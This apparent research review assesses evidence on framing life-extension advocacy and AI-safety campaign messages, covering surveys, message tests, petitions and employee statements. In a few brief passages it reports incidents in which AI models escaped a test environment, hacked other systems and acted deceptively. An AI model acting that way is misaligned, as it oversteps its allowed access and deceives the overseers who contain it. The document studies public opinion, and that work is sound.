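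Failed replications have weakened the evidence that reminders of death change attitudes or behaviour as predicted. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* cites a meta-analysis of 164 studies, which found an average correlation of 0.35 between these reminders and the predicted changes. That would be a respectable effect for social psychology, accounting for about 12% of the variation. But *Not so terrifying after all?*, which calls the earlier support "compelling and robust", reports a set of failed replications. Many Labs 4, a joint project by about 20 laboratories, also failed to reproduce a classic result. If researchers were more likely to publish successes than failures, the average in the meta-analysis is too high, and the true effect may be close to zero.

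Even if the effect is real, it could help advocates as easily as hurt them. *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* cites research in which people who strongly feared death wanted to live longer, and describes support for indefinite life extension as one way of coping with that fear. Terror management theory therefore gives advocates no good reason to avoid the word "death". De Grey's trance could still exist even if the theory is wrong, since people may prefer not to think about something they believe they can't change.

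### Tests of guaranteed health

Few experiments have tested the wording of life-extension messages, and most are small. The most obvious experiment would describe the same research to one randomly chosen group as extending "healthspan" and to another as extending "lifespan", then ask both whether the government should pay for it. Nobody appears to have published one. *Awareness, knowledge, and motivations about lifespan, healthspan, and Healthy Longevity Medicine* notes that there is little research on attitudes to healthspan.

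The closest substitutes are surveys that tell people to assume good health. In the fairer of the two surveys by Donner and colleagues, a guarantee of health raised the share who wanted to reach 120 from 57% to 74%. Temple and Underwood, in *Inquiry Into Which Area of the Life Extension Debate is Most Effective*, found a much larger difference in 2021 among about 85 pupils aged 16 and 17 at an international school near London. When asked whether they would like to live past 120, 39% said yes, and 80% did when the next question specified "health and vitality". But the pupils answered both questions in a row, so they could easily see what had changed and guess what the researcher expected.

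The pupils' reasons complicate the case for promising health. Only 4.3% of the benefits they listed concerned prolonged health, compared with 28% for having more time and 18% for loved ones. The pupils had just been told to assume good health, so perhaps they saw no need to mention it. Still, they seem to have wanted the extra time itself, and the promise of health seems to have removed an objection to it.

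*Bridging expectations and science* takes the results of Donner and colleagues to mean that people put healthspan first. But that survey never asked respondents to give up years for health, and many of them wanted to live indefinitely if they could stay healthy. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* did ask about the trade-off, and 64% preferred a shorter life free of decline to a longer one with frailty. That result is good evidence about end-of-life care but weaker evidence about a treatment for ageing, which would not normally require the trade-off.

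### Treatment or enhancement

The best-designed experiment is about human enhancement, not lifespan. In *Human Enhancement Technologies* (2026), Immordino, Macis and colleagues surveyed 5,556 American adults in October 2025. Each participant read one randomly chosen description of a gene-editing treatment or an implant that targeted ageing skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or memory and concentration. Some descriptions said the technology would restore people to normal levels, and others said it would take them beyond those levels.

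About 53% of the whole sample would have used the technology. Describing it as an enhancement lowered this share by 5.5 percentage points, about as much as replacing a 1% risk of mild side effects with a 1% risk of severe, lasting ones. In the infection and memory scenarios, about 22% of those who read the restorative wording would refuse the technology no matter how large the benefit, compared with about 32% of those who read the enhancement wording. The gap was 8.2 points when the researchers adjusted for the other features of the descriptions. The enhancement wording also lowered support for public subsidies by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

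LEAF was therefore right that people prefer treatment to enhancement, but the effect is modest. The technology's purpose mattered more. Use was 10.4 points higher for protection against infections than for better-looking skin, and support for subsidies was 0.8 points higher. In the skin scenario, which is the closest to ageing, the enhancement wording lowered use by about 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

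Temple and Underwood cite a British survey with a starker contrast. Most respondents supported therapeutic cloning for organ transplants and Parkinson's disease, but 74% opposed it for a healthy person who wanted to live longer. However, these are different uses of the technology, not different descriptions of the same use. A drug against ageing would be hard to classify as either treatment or life extension for healthy people. Giving an 80-year-old the heart of a 50-year-old restores something the person once had, but it also goes well beyond what is normal at 80.

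### Answers to the standard objections

Temple and Underwood also tested arguments. Each pupil watched one of three 15-minute videos, about the science of ageing, the ethics of life extension, or its social and personal effects. The third covered overpopulation and unequal access, and like the ethics video it gave both sides. Afterwards 79% of the pupils reported no change in their attitude. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of pupils:

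| Video | Pupils | Negative to positive | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Ethics | 28 | 1 | 3 |
| Social and personal effects | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The science video did best, but five converts are too few to rule out chance. The researcher also assigned the videos by class and had no control group that watched no video. The result at least fits de Grey's account, since people who defend ageing because it seems unavoidable should be more impressed by evidence that scientists can slow it than by a debate about whether they should.

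Discussion did no better in *Mixed views about radical life extension* (Alvarez, Mendoza and Danielson, 2015). The sample of 326 consisted mainly of university students in Norway and the Philippines. The students read short texts about life extension, with links to articles for and against the idea that it would cause overpopulation. After reading the texts, 83% agreed that its effect on population growth was a concern. Those in the participating classes then watched a seven-minute video and discussed the arguments, and most kept their original views. Because the students had the texts before they first answered, the comparison measures only the effect of the video and the discussion, and does not show whether a good written answer to overpopulation works.

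Inequality has received even less attention. Only Temple and Underwood seem to have tested an answer to it, in a video they showed to 20 pupils along with several other arguments. No experiment appears to have tested economic arguments for life extension.

Ordinary surveys can show which objections to life extension are common, but not which reply would overcome them. *How Do People Feel about Life Extension?* (2010) reports a survey that asked people to imagine living past 150. Of those surveyed, 58% had ethical concerns, most often that it was "unnatural". They all read the same description, so the results don't show whether a different one would have worried them less. Rosenthal and colleagues chose the term "health optimization" for their Singapore survey because no trial had shown that the medicines extend healthy people's lives, but they also used only one wording. *Public alignment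 with longevity biotechnology* (2025) suggests that two decades of studies have often emphasised longer life over healthspan, so researchers may have mostly measured opinion of the less popular description.

### The longevity dividend

Governments have their own reason to care about ageing, because they pay for much of old people's care. The "longevity dividend" is the argument that slowing ageing would repay its cost through lower medical spending and longer working lives. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues presented it to American policymakers in 2006, with the goal of delaying ageing by about seven years. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every seven years, so such a delay would roughly halve the risk at each age.

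This frame lets a politician avoid arguing about whether death is bad. Its weakness is that people who live longer draw pensions for longer unless they retire later. Most will also still fall ill eventually, so some of the savings may only be postponed costs.

*Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* (2025) separates what a health system would save from what individuals would gain. It models three degrees of control over the pace of ageing in Switzerland, partly using Dutch healthcare data. In the model, life expectancy rises by 0.8 to 3.6 years from a baseline of 84.3, and the value to individuals is highest in the scenario where lifespan and quality of life both improve most. Even this economic argument therefore counts longer life as a benefit, though to individuals rather than to the health system.

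The dividend argument at least addresses the economic objection, which in Pew's survey was the objection most closely tied to people's overall view of life extension. But people may expect economic harm because they already dislike life extension, in which case an economic argument would change few minds.

At the Berkeley conference, the Lifespan Research Institute's reporter gave the opening talk and argued for leading with the moral case and "sealing the deal" with the economic one. The reporter proposed making longevity a human right, because a society that recognises a right must try to fulfil it, as it does with education, whereas an investment has to show some prospect of a return. Advocates could then demand money before any scientific breakthrough. The language of rights might also answer the charge that longevity is for billionaires. But governments can't yet provide a treatment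 for ageing the way they can provide schools, so a finance minister would probably still ask what the money was likely to achieve.

Melissa King and Bernard Siegel of the Healthspan Action Coalition planned a similar campaign for 2026 that would present healthspan as a right. Their choice shows that a moral argument can be about health instead of death.

### What a promise of health wins support for

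Companies and doctors may only need to promise better health to persuade people to take a drug against ageing, since the Singapore respondents' willingness to take one hardly depended on how long they wanted to live. If such a drug works, the people who take it will live longer whether or not they wanted to.

*The Geroscience Perspective on One Health* explains, however, that the public and policymakers see research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease as saving lives, but may think that research on ageing "merely extends life", partly because nobody officially dies of ageing. Someone who hears only that health in old age matters could reasonably conclude that research funding should go to cancer and Alzheimer's.

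The National Institute on Aging divides its budget much as de Grey feared. By Barzilai's figures, it gives about $346 million to its division for the biology of ageing and billions to neuroscience. But this doesn't show that cautious wording caused the imbalance. Dementia research has the support of patients, grieving families and experienced lobbyists, and would probably attract more money whatever geroscientists said.

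Some evidence also suggests that the public will support ageing research that doesn't promise better health. Temple and Underwood cite an Australian survey in which 65% supported research on life extension, although only 35% would use the results. People may be more willing to support research into something than to want it for themselves.

On this evidence, promising better health makes treatments more acceptable, but the promise alone probably wins support mainly for ordinary medicine. It could win more support for ageing research if advocates also explained that ageing drives many diseases at once, so slowing it might delay them all. LEAF's advice included this explanation, but a slogan about "healthy ageing" leaves it out. Advocates who include it need not deny that people would also live longer, and a denial would be hard to defend because people who stay healthy tend to live longer.

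## Extinction or nearer harms: what tests of AI messages found

AI-safety campaigners can warn people about extinction or about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children and data centres that strain the local water supply. One study in the United States and one in Britain have compared these messages, and extinction came last in both. But other experiments have found that warnings of catastrophe change what people believe. Campaigners still disagree about which message to lead with, partly because someone who signs a petition about water may not care about laws to prevent extinction.

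### Ranking messages against each other

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by researchers from Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

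They used MaxDiff (short for maximum difference scaling), a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling item from small sets. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. A respondent therefore saw each message three or four times on average, usually next to different rivals, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample. The simplest way to turn such choices into a score is

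score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often. When pollsters ask people to rate messages one at a time, many rate everything highly. MaxDiff makes them choose, and choosing the best and worst of four messages is much easier than ranking all 18.

Among the themes tested, jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children scored similarly, so the wording of that theme may not matter much. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average.

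The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore". The other two mental health messages averaged about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so its rank depends a lot on how well the researchers happened to write them, and someone might still write a much better message about extinction.

The abstract's claim that existential risk came last "across all demographics" is also slightly overstated. In the detailed results, the theme came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception probably matters to anyone who recruits students.

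*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations, but concedes that nobody has tested them on messages about AI. The first is terror management theory, the disputed idea that reminders of death make people defensive. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic to them. The third is that people engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

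The ranking does not fit these explanations well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality, which do not. They also did better than messages about mental health, though far more people have personal experience of poor mental health than of nuclear or biological weapons. People may already believe that such weapons can kill them but not yet believe this of AI. The researchers suggest that global security fears at the time raised the scores.

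The researchers also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The timing suggests that one family's story interested people in regulation more than years of expert warnings had. But searching for a topic takes far less commitment than campaigning on it, and the researchers call such data volatile.

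Seismic runs campaigns on AI, so its researchers were testing messages they might later use. That gives them a reason to want an accurate answer, but also to publish one that suits their strategy. In their favour, the result went against their own experience, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act.

### Why last place need not mean failure

A MaxDiff score compares a message only with the other messages in the test. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once and pick the most and least compelling, and the formula converts their picks into scores. Suppose a separate experiment shows each message to a different group and counts how many people then write to a representative. Without any message, 10% write.

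| Invented message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | MaxDiff score | Wrote after reading only this message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 | 16% |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 | 15% |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 | 14% |
| Extinction | 10 | 55 | −0.45 | 13% |

The extinction message scores very low here, yet it raises the share of people who write from 10% to 13%, half the increase the jobs message produces. The four scores add up to zero because every "most compelling" pick comes with a "least compelling" pick. Unless all four messages tie, at least one must therefore score below zero, even if every one of them works. Four messages that all fail could also produce the same scores. If the researchers replaced the jobs and children messages with two dull ones about copyright, extinction might move up to second or first place without becoming more persuasive.

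The average also doesn't show that ten people found extinction the most compelling message. A small organisation that needs a few committed volunteers might reasonably prefer a message that excites ten people and bores the rest to one that everybody mildly likes. But a campaign that can afford only one advertisement for the general public should still choose the jobs message in this example, and the real ranking is useful for making that kind of choice.

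### Willingness to act after reading

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 participants. According to the lab's own account in ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, the arguments included environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Jobs ranked much lower, although people mention them most often unprompted, and extinction came last.

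A forum post about the trial, which the lab published in March 2026, gives scores on an index of willingness to act among British adults. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These figures are second-hand, and a top score of exactly 100 suggests the lab rescaled its results. If so, a score of 14 does not mean the extinction argument moved a seventh as many people as the environmental one. The post also says more than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

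The lab originally proposed a smaller study in its funding request on Manifund, with about 1,600 participants and eight conditions, in which different groups would read about different harms. If the lab divided its eventual sample evenly among the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one. If a quarter of each group signed the petition, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about seven percentage points. A trial of that size can detect a wide gap between the top and bottom arguments, but it can't reliably rank the ones in the middle.

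The lab's funders may also have preferred one answer. The lab lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors in the Manifund request. That fund has since moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and the article in ZNetwork urges other donors to do the same. The forum post describes the trial as pre-registered, meaning that the lab recorded its plan in advance. This limits how far anyone could steer the analysis, but a researcher could still write a better argument about water than about extinction.

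Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab could randomly assign arguments but not feelings, so people who are inclined to act may also get angry more easily. Still, it makes sense that data centres would do well, because a company wants to build one in a particular place and needs planning permission and a water permit, which a named official can refuse. Superintelligence offers no comparable local decision to oppose. MIRI's "Do Not Accept" campaign, with its imaginary contract, can be read as an attempt to make people angry about extinction instead of sad. Neither study tested a message like that, as far as their published accounts show.

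### Why the two rankings disagree about jobs

Messages about jobs did best in the American study but only moderately well in the British one, probably in part because the studies asked people to do different things. The American study asked them to pick the most compelling of several short messages, which takes a few seconds and involves no commitment. Social Change Lab's British study asked people about taking action after reading an argument, and a person can find a threat to jobs compelling without seeing how a petition would help. Seismic's focus groups fit this explanation, since participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

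The two studies also tested different themes. Seismic's study had no message about the environment. Social Change Lab's trial apparently had no argument specifically about children, and its argument about damage to relationships in general is a poor substitute. Neither study therefore compared environmental damage, which ranked first in the British trial, with messages about children, which ranked second in the American study.

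Country and timing matter too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes the strength of the jobs theme partly to American worries about inflation and living costs, and notes that European workers generally have stronger legal protection. Campaigners therefore shouldn't assume that jobs will come first in Britain or water in America. But extinction came last in both studies despite their differences in method, themes and country, so that result is unlikely to be an accident of either one.

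The findings on style are less consistent. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends vivid stories, based on an experiment with fictional scenarios that its researchers drafted with ChatGPT in 2023. In Seismic's tests, plain statements of a tangible risk did better than emotional storytelling for jobs and children, and the worst mental-health message was a story. Both findings could be right if vivid details help when people recognise the situation but put them off otherwise.

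### Whether warnings of catastrophe change minds

Critics of the AI industry object to extinction messages for a different reason. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the industry exaggerates the threat of apocalypse, which misdirects both opposition and regulation. On this view, worrying about superintelligence takes people's attention away from biased software and lost wages.

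Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

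These experiments are the strongest evidence that extinction messages work at all, because they were large and assigned the headlines at random. They also show that the messages don't distract ordinary readers from nearer harms, at least over a single session. But a parliament has limited time for debate, and a minister who spends it on superintelligence may well neglect something else.

A smaller experiment found a mixed effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that a system "thinks", changes people's opinions of it. It made little or no difference among 718 Americans. To check that reading could change opinions within one session, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social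 harms.

The Doomsday readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively and lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change of opinion with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. A larger factor means stronger evidence that opinions changed, not necessarily a larger change.

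The study was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' beliefs about humans losing control of AI. That is disappointing for campaigners, since this belief is the closest to the one they want to spread. With only 97 readers, and different questions before and after, the study could easily have missed a modest change. The packet also mixed extinction with other harms, so it is impossible to tell which part caused any change in readers' views.

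The loss of confidence in testing could help or hurt a campaign, depending on its goal. Someone who thinks no test can make AI safe may be more willing to ban the most powerful systems, but may also see little point in a law that requires companies to test them.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after Soares's book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

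The median answer rose by 20 points, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven brackets, and the median moved from the 40–60% bracket to the next one up, which counts as 20 points even if people's views changed only slightly. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 in this group raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. If a similar pattern held elsewhere, campaigners would gain more from one talk to newcomers than from several to people who already follow the debate.

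But even the newcomers had chosen to attend, and the audience's starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Forty people took only the first survey, so the results omit any of them who left unconvinced. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from social pressure in the lecture hall. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The event is decent evidence that a long, two-sided discussion can persuade interested people, but hardly any evidence of how a poster would affect everyone else.

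### Warnings from the people who build it

Campaigners often quote warnings from the heads of AI companies that their own products could be catastrophic. Many people suspect them of having a motive other than concern, although the warnings seem a strong argument because company heads have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, presents the view of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who calls the companies' approach "a ploy for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru would prefer to hold the companies liable under existing laws. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the warnings give the people whose money and data sustain the technology a reason to demand more from the companies than promises of economic growth.

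Ordinary listeners are divided too. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm ran with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. The script in the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

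For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. People also began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, and the new script had itself acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

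Other changes to the script may explain some of the improvement, which Engagious largely credits to the incident. The firm dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI had not believed about themselves, and added the claim that it is dehumanising. Different people may also have attended the two rounds, and Engagious doesn't say how many took part. The result is promising, and a randomised experiment could check it fairly easily.

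It does fit other evidence. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed opinions although its subject was as close to extinction as AI takeover is. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains this by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Until recently AI-safety campaigners had no equivalent, and had to rely on forecasts and the authority of the forecasters. Listeners may also think that Altman is advertising his product when he calls it dangerous, but they can't dismiss an incident such as a hacked system in the same way.

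A speaker's reputation could matter as much as the message. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job and unvested shares at Anthropic to warn people, had much less to gain than a chief executive who warns about AI and keeps building it. Nobody appears to have compared the same warning from both kinds of speaker.

Engagious also played its groups a script by the other side, which promised rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims, and found them no more credible than the threat from AI. Life-extension advocates who expect AI to solve ageing may meet similar disbelief if they say so publicly.

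Campaigners could also try to make a future danger feel personal. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy has failed, described in *The As-If Machine*. They tested it on cuts to science funding, with 1,007 people, and on a cyberattack against satellites, with 894. Writing a story made the danger feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

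Neither experiment was about AI risk, and the researchers measured policy support differently in each. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that people ignore extinction merely because it feels remote. Making a problem feel close doesn't guarantee that people will support a particular solution. Life-extension advocates have the same reason for caution, since much of what they want is science funding.

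### Support for the wrong laws

If campaigners lead with nearer harms and public pressure leads to a law, that law will address the harms people complained about, but it may do nothing about superintelligence.

In Uruguay, for example, campaigners went to court in 2022 to find out how much drinking water a planned Google data centre would use for cooling, and learned that it was two million gallons a day. According to the ZNetwork article, the project went ahead after Google agreed to make it smaller and to stop using water for cooling. This was a victory for people worried about water, but a slightly smaller data centre with better cooling does almost nothing to address worries about extinction.

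Other nearer harms have similar remedies:

| What people complain about | What might satisfy them | Likely effect on the most powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Water and electricity use | Different cooling or a different site | Somewhat slower or dearer construction |
| Lost jobs | Retraining or payments to workers | None |
| Chatbots that hurt children | Age limits and parental controls | Almost none |
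| Extinction | An enforced pause or ban | Delays or prevents them |

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that the remedies need not be so narrow. Public anger about a child's death could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would also help against catastrophic risks. The paper compares this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged over time into a lasting political cause, "the environment". Once a regulator exists, with inspectors and the power to demand documents, parliament can give it more duties.

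The Netherlands offers some support. A local fight over a Meta data centre in Zeewolde ended with national limits on where companies could build the largest data centres, far more than the residents had originally sought. But the limits addressed the same harm the residents had campaigned against, and they did not lead to rules on what companies may compute in data centres.

Safety tests have a similar limitation. A regulator that checks how a chatbot talks to teenagers has little reason to check whether it could escape human control. Such tests would also usually happen before a product's release, but a superintelligent system could become dangerous while its developer was still using it in private. Campaigners would have to fight for each extension of the tests against an industry that could cite the narrower rules it had already accepted as proof that it was regulated.

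*From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts that a campaign about nearer harms could go no further than age restrictions or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without building any wider capacity to regulate AI. It also accepts that the industry could dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. It argues that AI safety makes no progress without public pressure, that warnings of extinction have failed to produce that pressure, and that campaigners who turn to nearer harms must deliberately connect each one to broader laws.

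A campaign may not need to persuade anybody that AI could kill everyone, depending on the law it wants. In Engagious's first round, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them.

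None of the six was a ban on superintelligence. Someone could support a ban to protect jobs, but it is a drastic way to do so, and the industry might easily win that person over with a smaller concession. MIRI and ControlAI therefore probably need people who believe in the danger itself. The extinction message does worst with the public, but it can do well in private briefings. ControlAI has already found over a hundred British lawmakers willing to sign a statement citing warnings of extinction.

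Lawmakers and the public talk to each other, so campaigners would run into trouble if they talked to lawmakers about extinction and to everyone else about jobs and water, even if these results seem to favour it. A lawmaker who privately favours a ban would hear from constituents about electricity bills and have a good excuse to deal with those first. Voters who later learned that the campaign had been about extinction all along might feel misled.

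A combined message avoids some of this. Engagious's recommended script begins with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the escaped model, then raises future catastrophe and ends with specific laws. PauseAI gives its members similar advice. This works better for harms that show a company failing to control its own system. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, against its maker's wishes, a campaigner can go from there to larger failures of control without changing the subject. Water use has no such connection, so the harm that gets the most signatures may be a worse starting point than one that ranks below it.

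A direct test would not be expensive. Social Change Lab budgeted only $13,175 to recruit participants for its original experiments. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about water, jobs, children, extinction or a combination, and then ask which laws they would sign a petition for. The choices could include a moratorium on data centres, age limits, compulsory testing and a ban on superintelligence. A second survey some months later could check whether people who first read about nearer harms had become more receptive to warnings about extinction. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes that the AI safety field set up a neutral body to do such research for everyone, modelled on Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns audience research into free advice on how to talk about climate change. Campaigners might trust its results more than those of a rival group with its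 own strategy to defend.

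## From agreement to action: signatures, protests, donations and votes

Most people who agree with a cause never do anything for it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered American voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, which would be more than 40 million people. By February 2026, ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, a petition that cites warnings of extinction and demands binding rules against dangerous AI models, had just over 200,000 signatures, though signing takes only a minute. Even if every signer were an American voter who thought extinction likely, only about one in 200 such voters would have signed.

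### Why people who agree stay at home

The gap exists partly because nearly all of those voters put other issues first. Another reason is that one more signature changes almost nothing, and a good law protects people whether or not they marched for it.

People also need to know what to ask for and whom to ask. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder new to AI safety, argues that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight, and that superintelligence is none of these.

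A petition from 2025 made a much clearer request, and its signers knew who would decide and roughly when. Congress was considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. According to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, the signers wanted senators to let states keep enforcing their laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. State officials from both parties had also objected, so the petition was probably a small part of the pressure.

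A petition can attract many signatures and still fail. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal Britain's Online Safety Act, over twice as many as had signed ControlAI's. Parliament debated repeal and rejected it, and ministers have since tightened the law. The forum post attributes this to cross-party support for protecting children, which seems right, since a government can easily ignore a petition when granting it would anger an equally large group.

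### Letters and petitions about AI

The early letters on AI relied on who signed them. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) included Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and the heads of several AI companies. The statement showed ordinary readers that experts were worried but gave them nothing to do. Later campaigners could still cite it when someone called extinction a fringe concern.

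In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute opened a statement for anyone to sign, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists agreed that it could be built safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported 50,000 signatures, and the institute's October newsletter reported almost 65,000.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, was an attempt to build a broader coalition. By mid-July, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had endorsed it, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. ControlAI and PauseAI also signed. These groups disagree about a great deal, but the declaration's main demand, that humans stay in charge of AI, is broad enough for all of them to support.

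Ekō, a group that campaigns on many issues, has been collecting signatures from the public for the declaration. Ekō's *The Human Statement* showed 340,000 signatures in early September 2026, against a target of one million. Each signer gets a personal link to send to three friends.

| Petition or statement | Main demand | Signatures | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Almost 65,000 | October 2025 |
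| ControlAI's petition | Binding rules against dangerous AI models | Over 200,000 | February 2026 |
| Ekō's petition | Meaningful human control of powerful AI | 340,000 | September 2026 |

The mildest demand has the most signatures, but that may have little to do with its wording. Ekō can email people who signed its earlier petitions on other subjects, and the superintelligence statement was only days or weeks old when the newsletters reported those numbers. Many people have probably signed more than one of the three, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

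It is also unclear whether lawmakers have received Ekō's signatures. Ekō promises in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* that the declaration's organisers will deliver it to policymakers and company executives. In November a related sign-up page, *Pro Human Declaration*, still carried an appeal for help to reach a million names before delivery. The drawback of waiting is that the American midterm elections, when candidates had most reason to care about 340,000 names, took place in the meantime.

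### Team Human

Team Human is the most ambitious attempt so far to turn an online audience into a political force. The Center for AI Safety announced it in October 2026 as a public movement for an international agreement to slow down AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*). The video creators who lead it have more than 300 million subscribers combined, according to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*.

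The number of people is much smaller than the number of subscriptions, because many people subscribe to several of the channels. Mark Rober, a former engineer who makes science videos, has 83 million subscribers. Kurzgesagt, which also made the films on ageing, has 26 million. Some subscribers are also too young to vote. Still, if one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, Team Human would have 300,000 signatures, nearly as many as Ekō.

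Team Human does not appear to have published a signature count or reported a delivery to lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety was due to take the signatures to Washington and Brussels in the autumn. The campaign also asks for each signer's postal code so it can send the signature to that person's representative. This is better than a single worldwide total, because politicians care most about people who can vote for them.

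The three creators signed the same statement for different reasons. It calls for a global slowdown because AI is advancing faster than people can control it. Only the maker of Joseph's Machines gave that reason, citing an incident in July 2026 in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos signed to fight misinformation. A politician could satisfy Nikole and Hoyos with much less than a global slowdown.

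### Employees who ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

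Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that the signatories were not calling for a pause or slowdown now. They wanted to make one possible later. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 to 1,171, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 the next day. By October it had passed 1,300.

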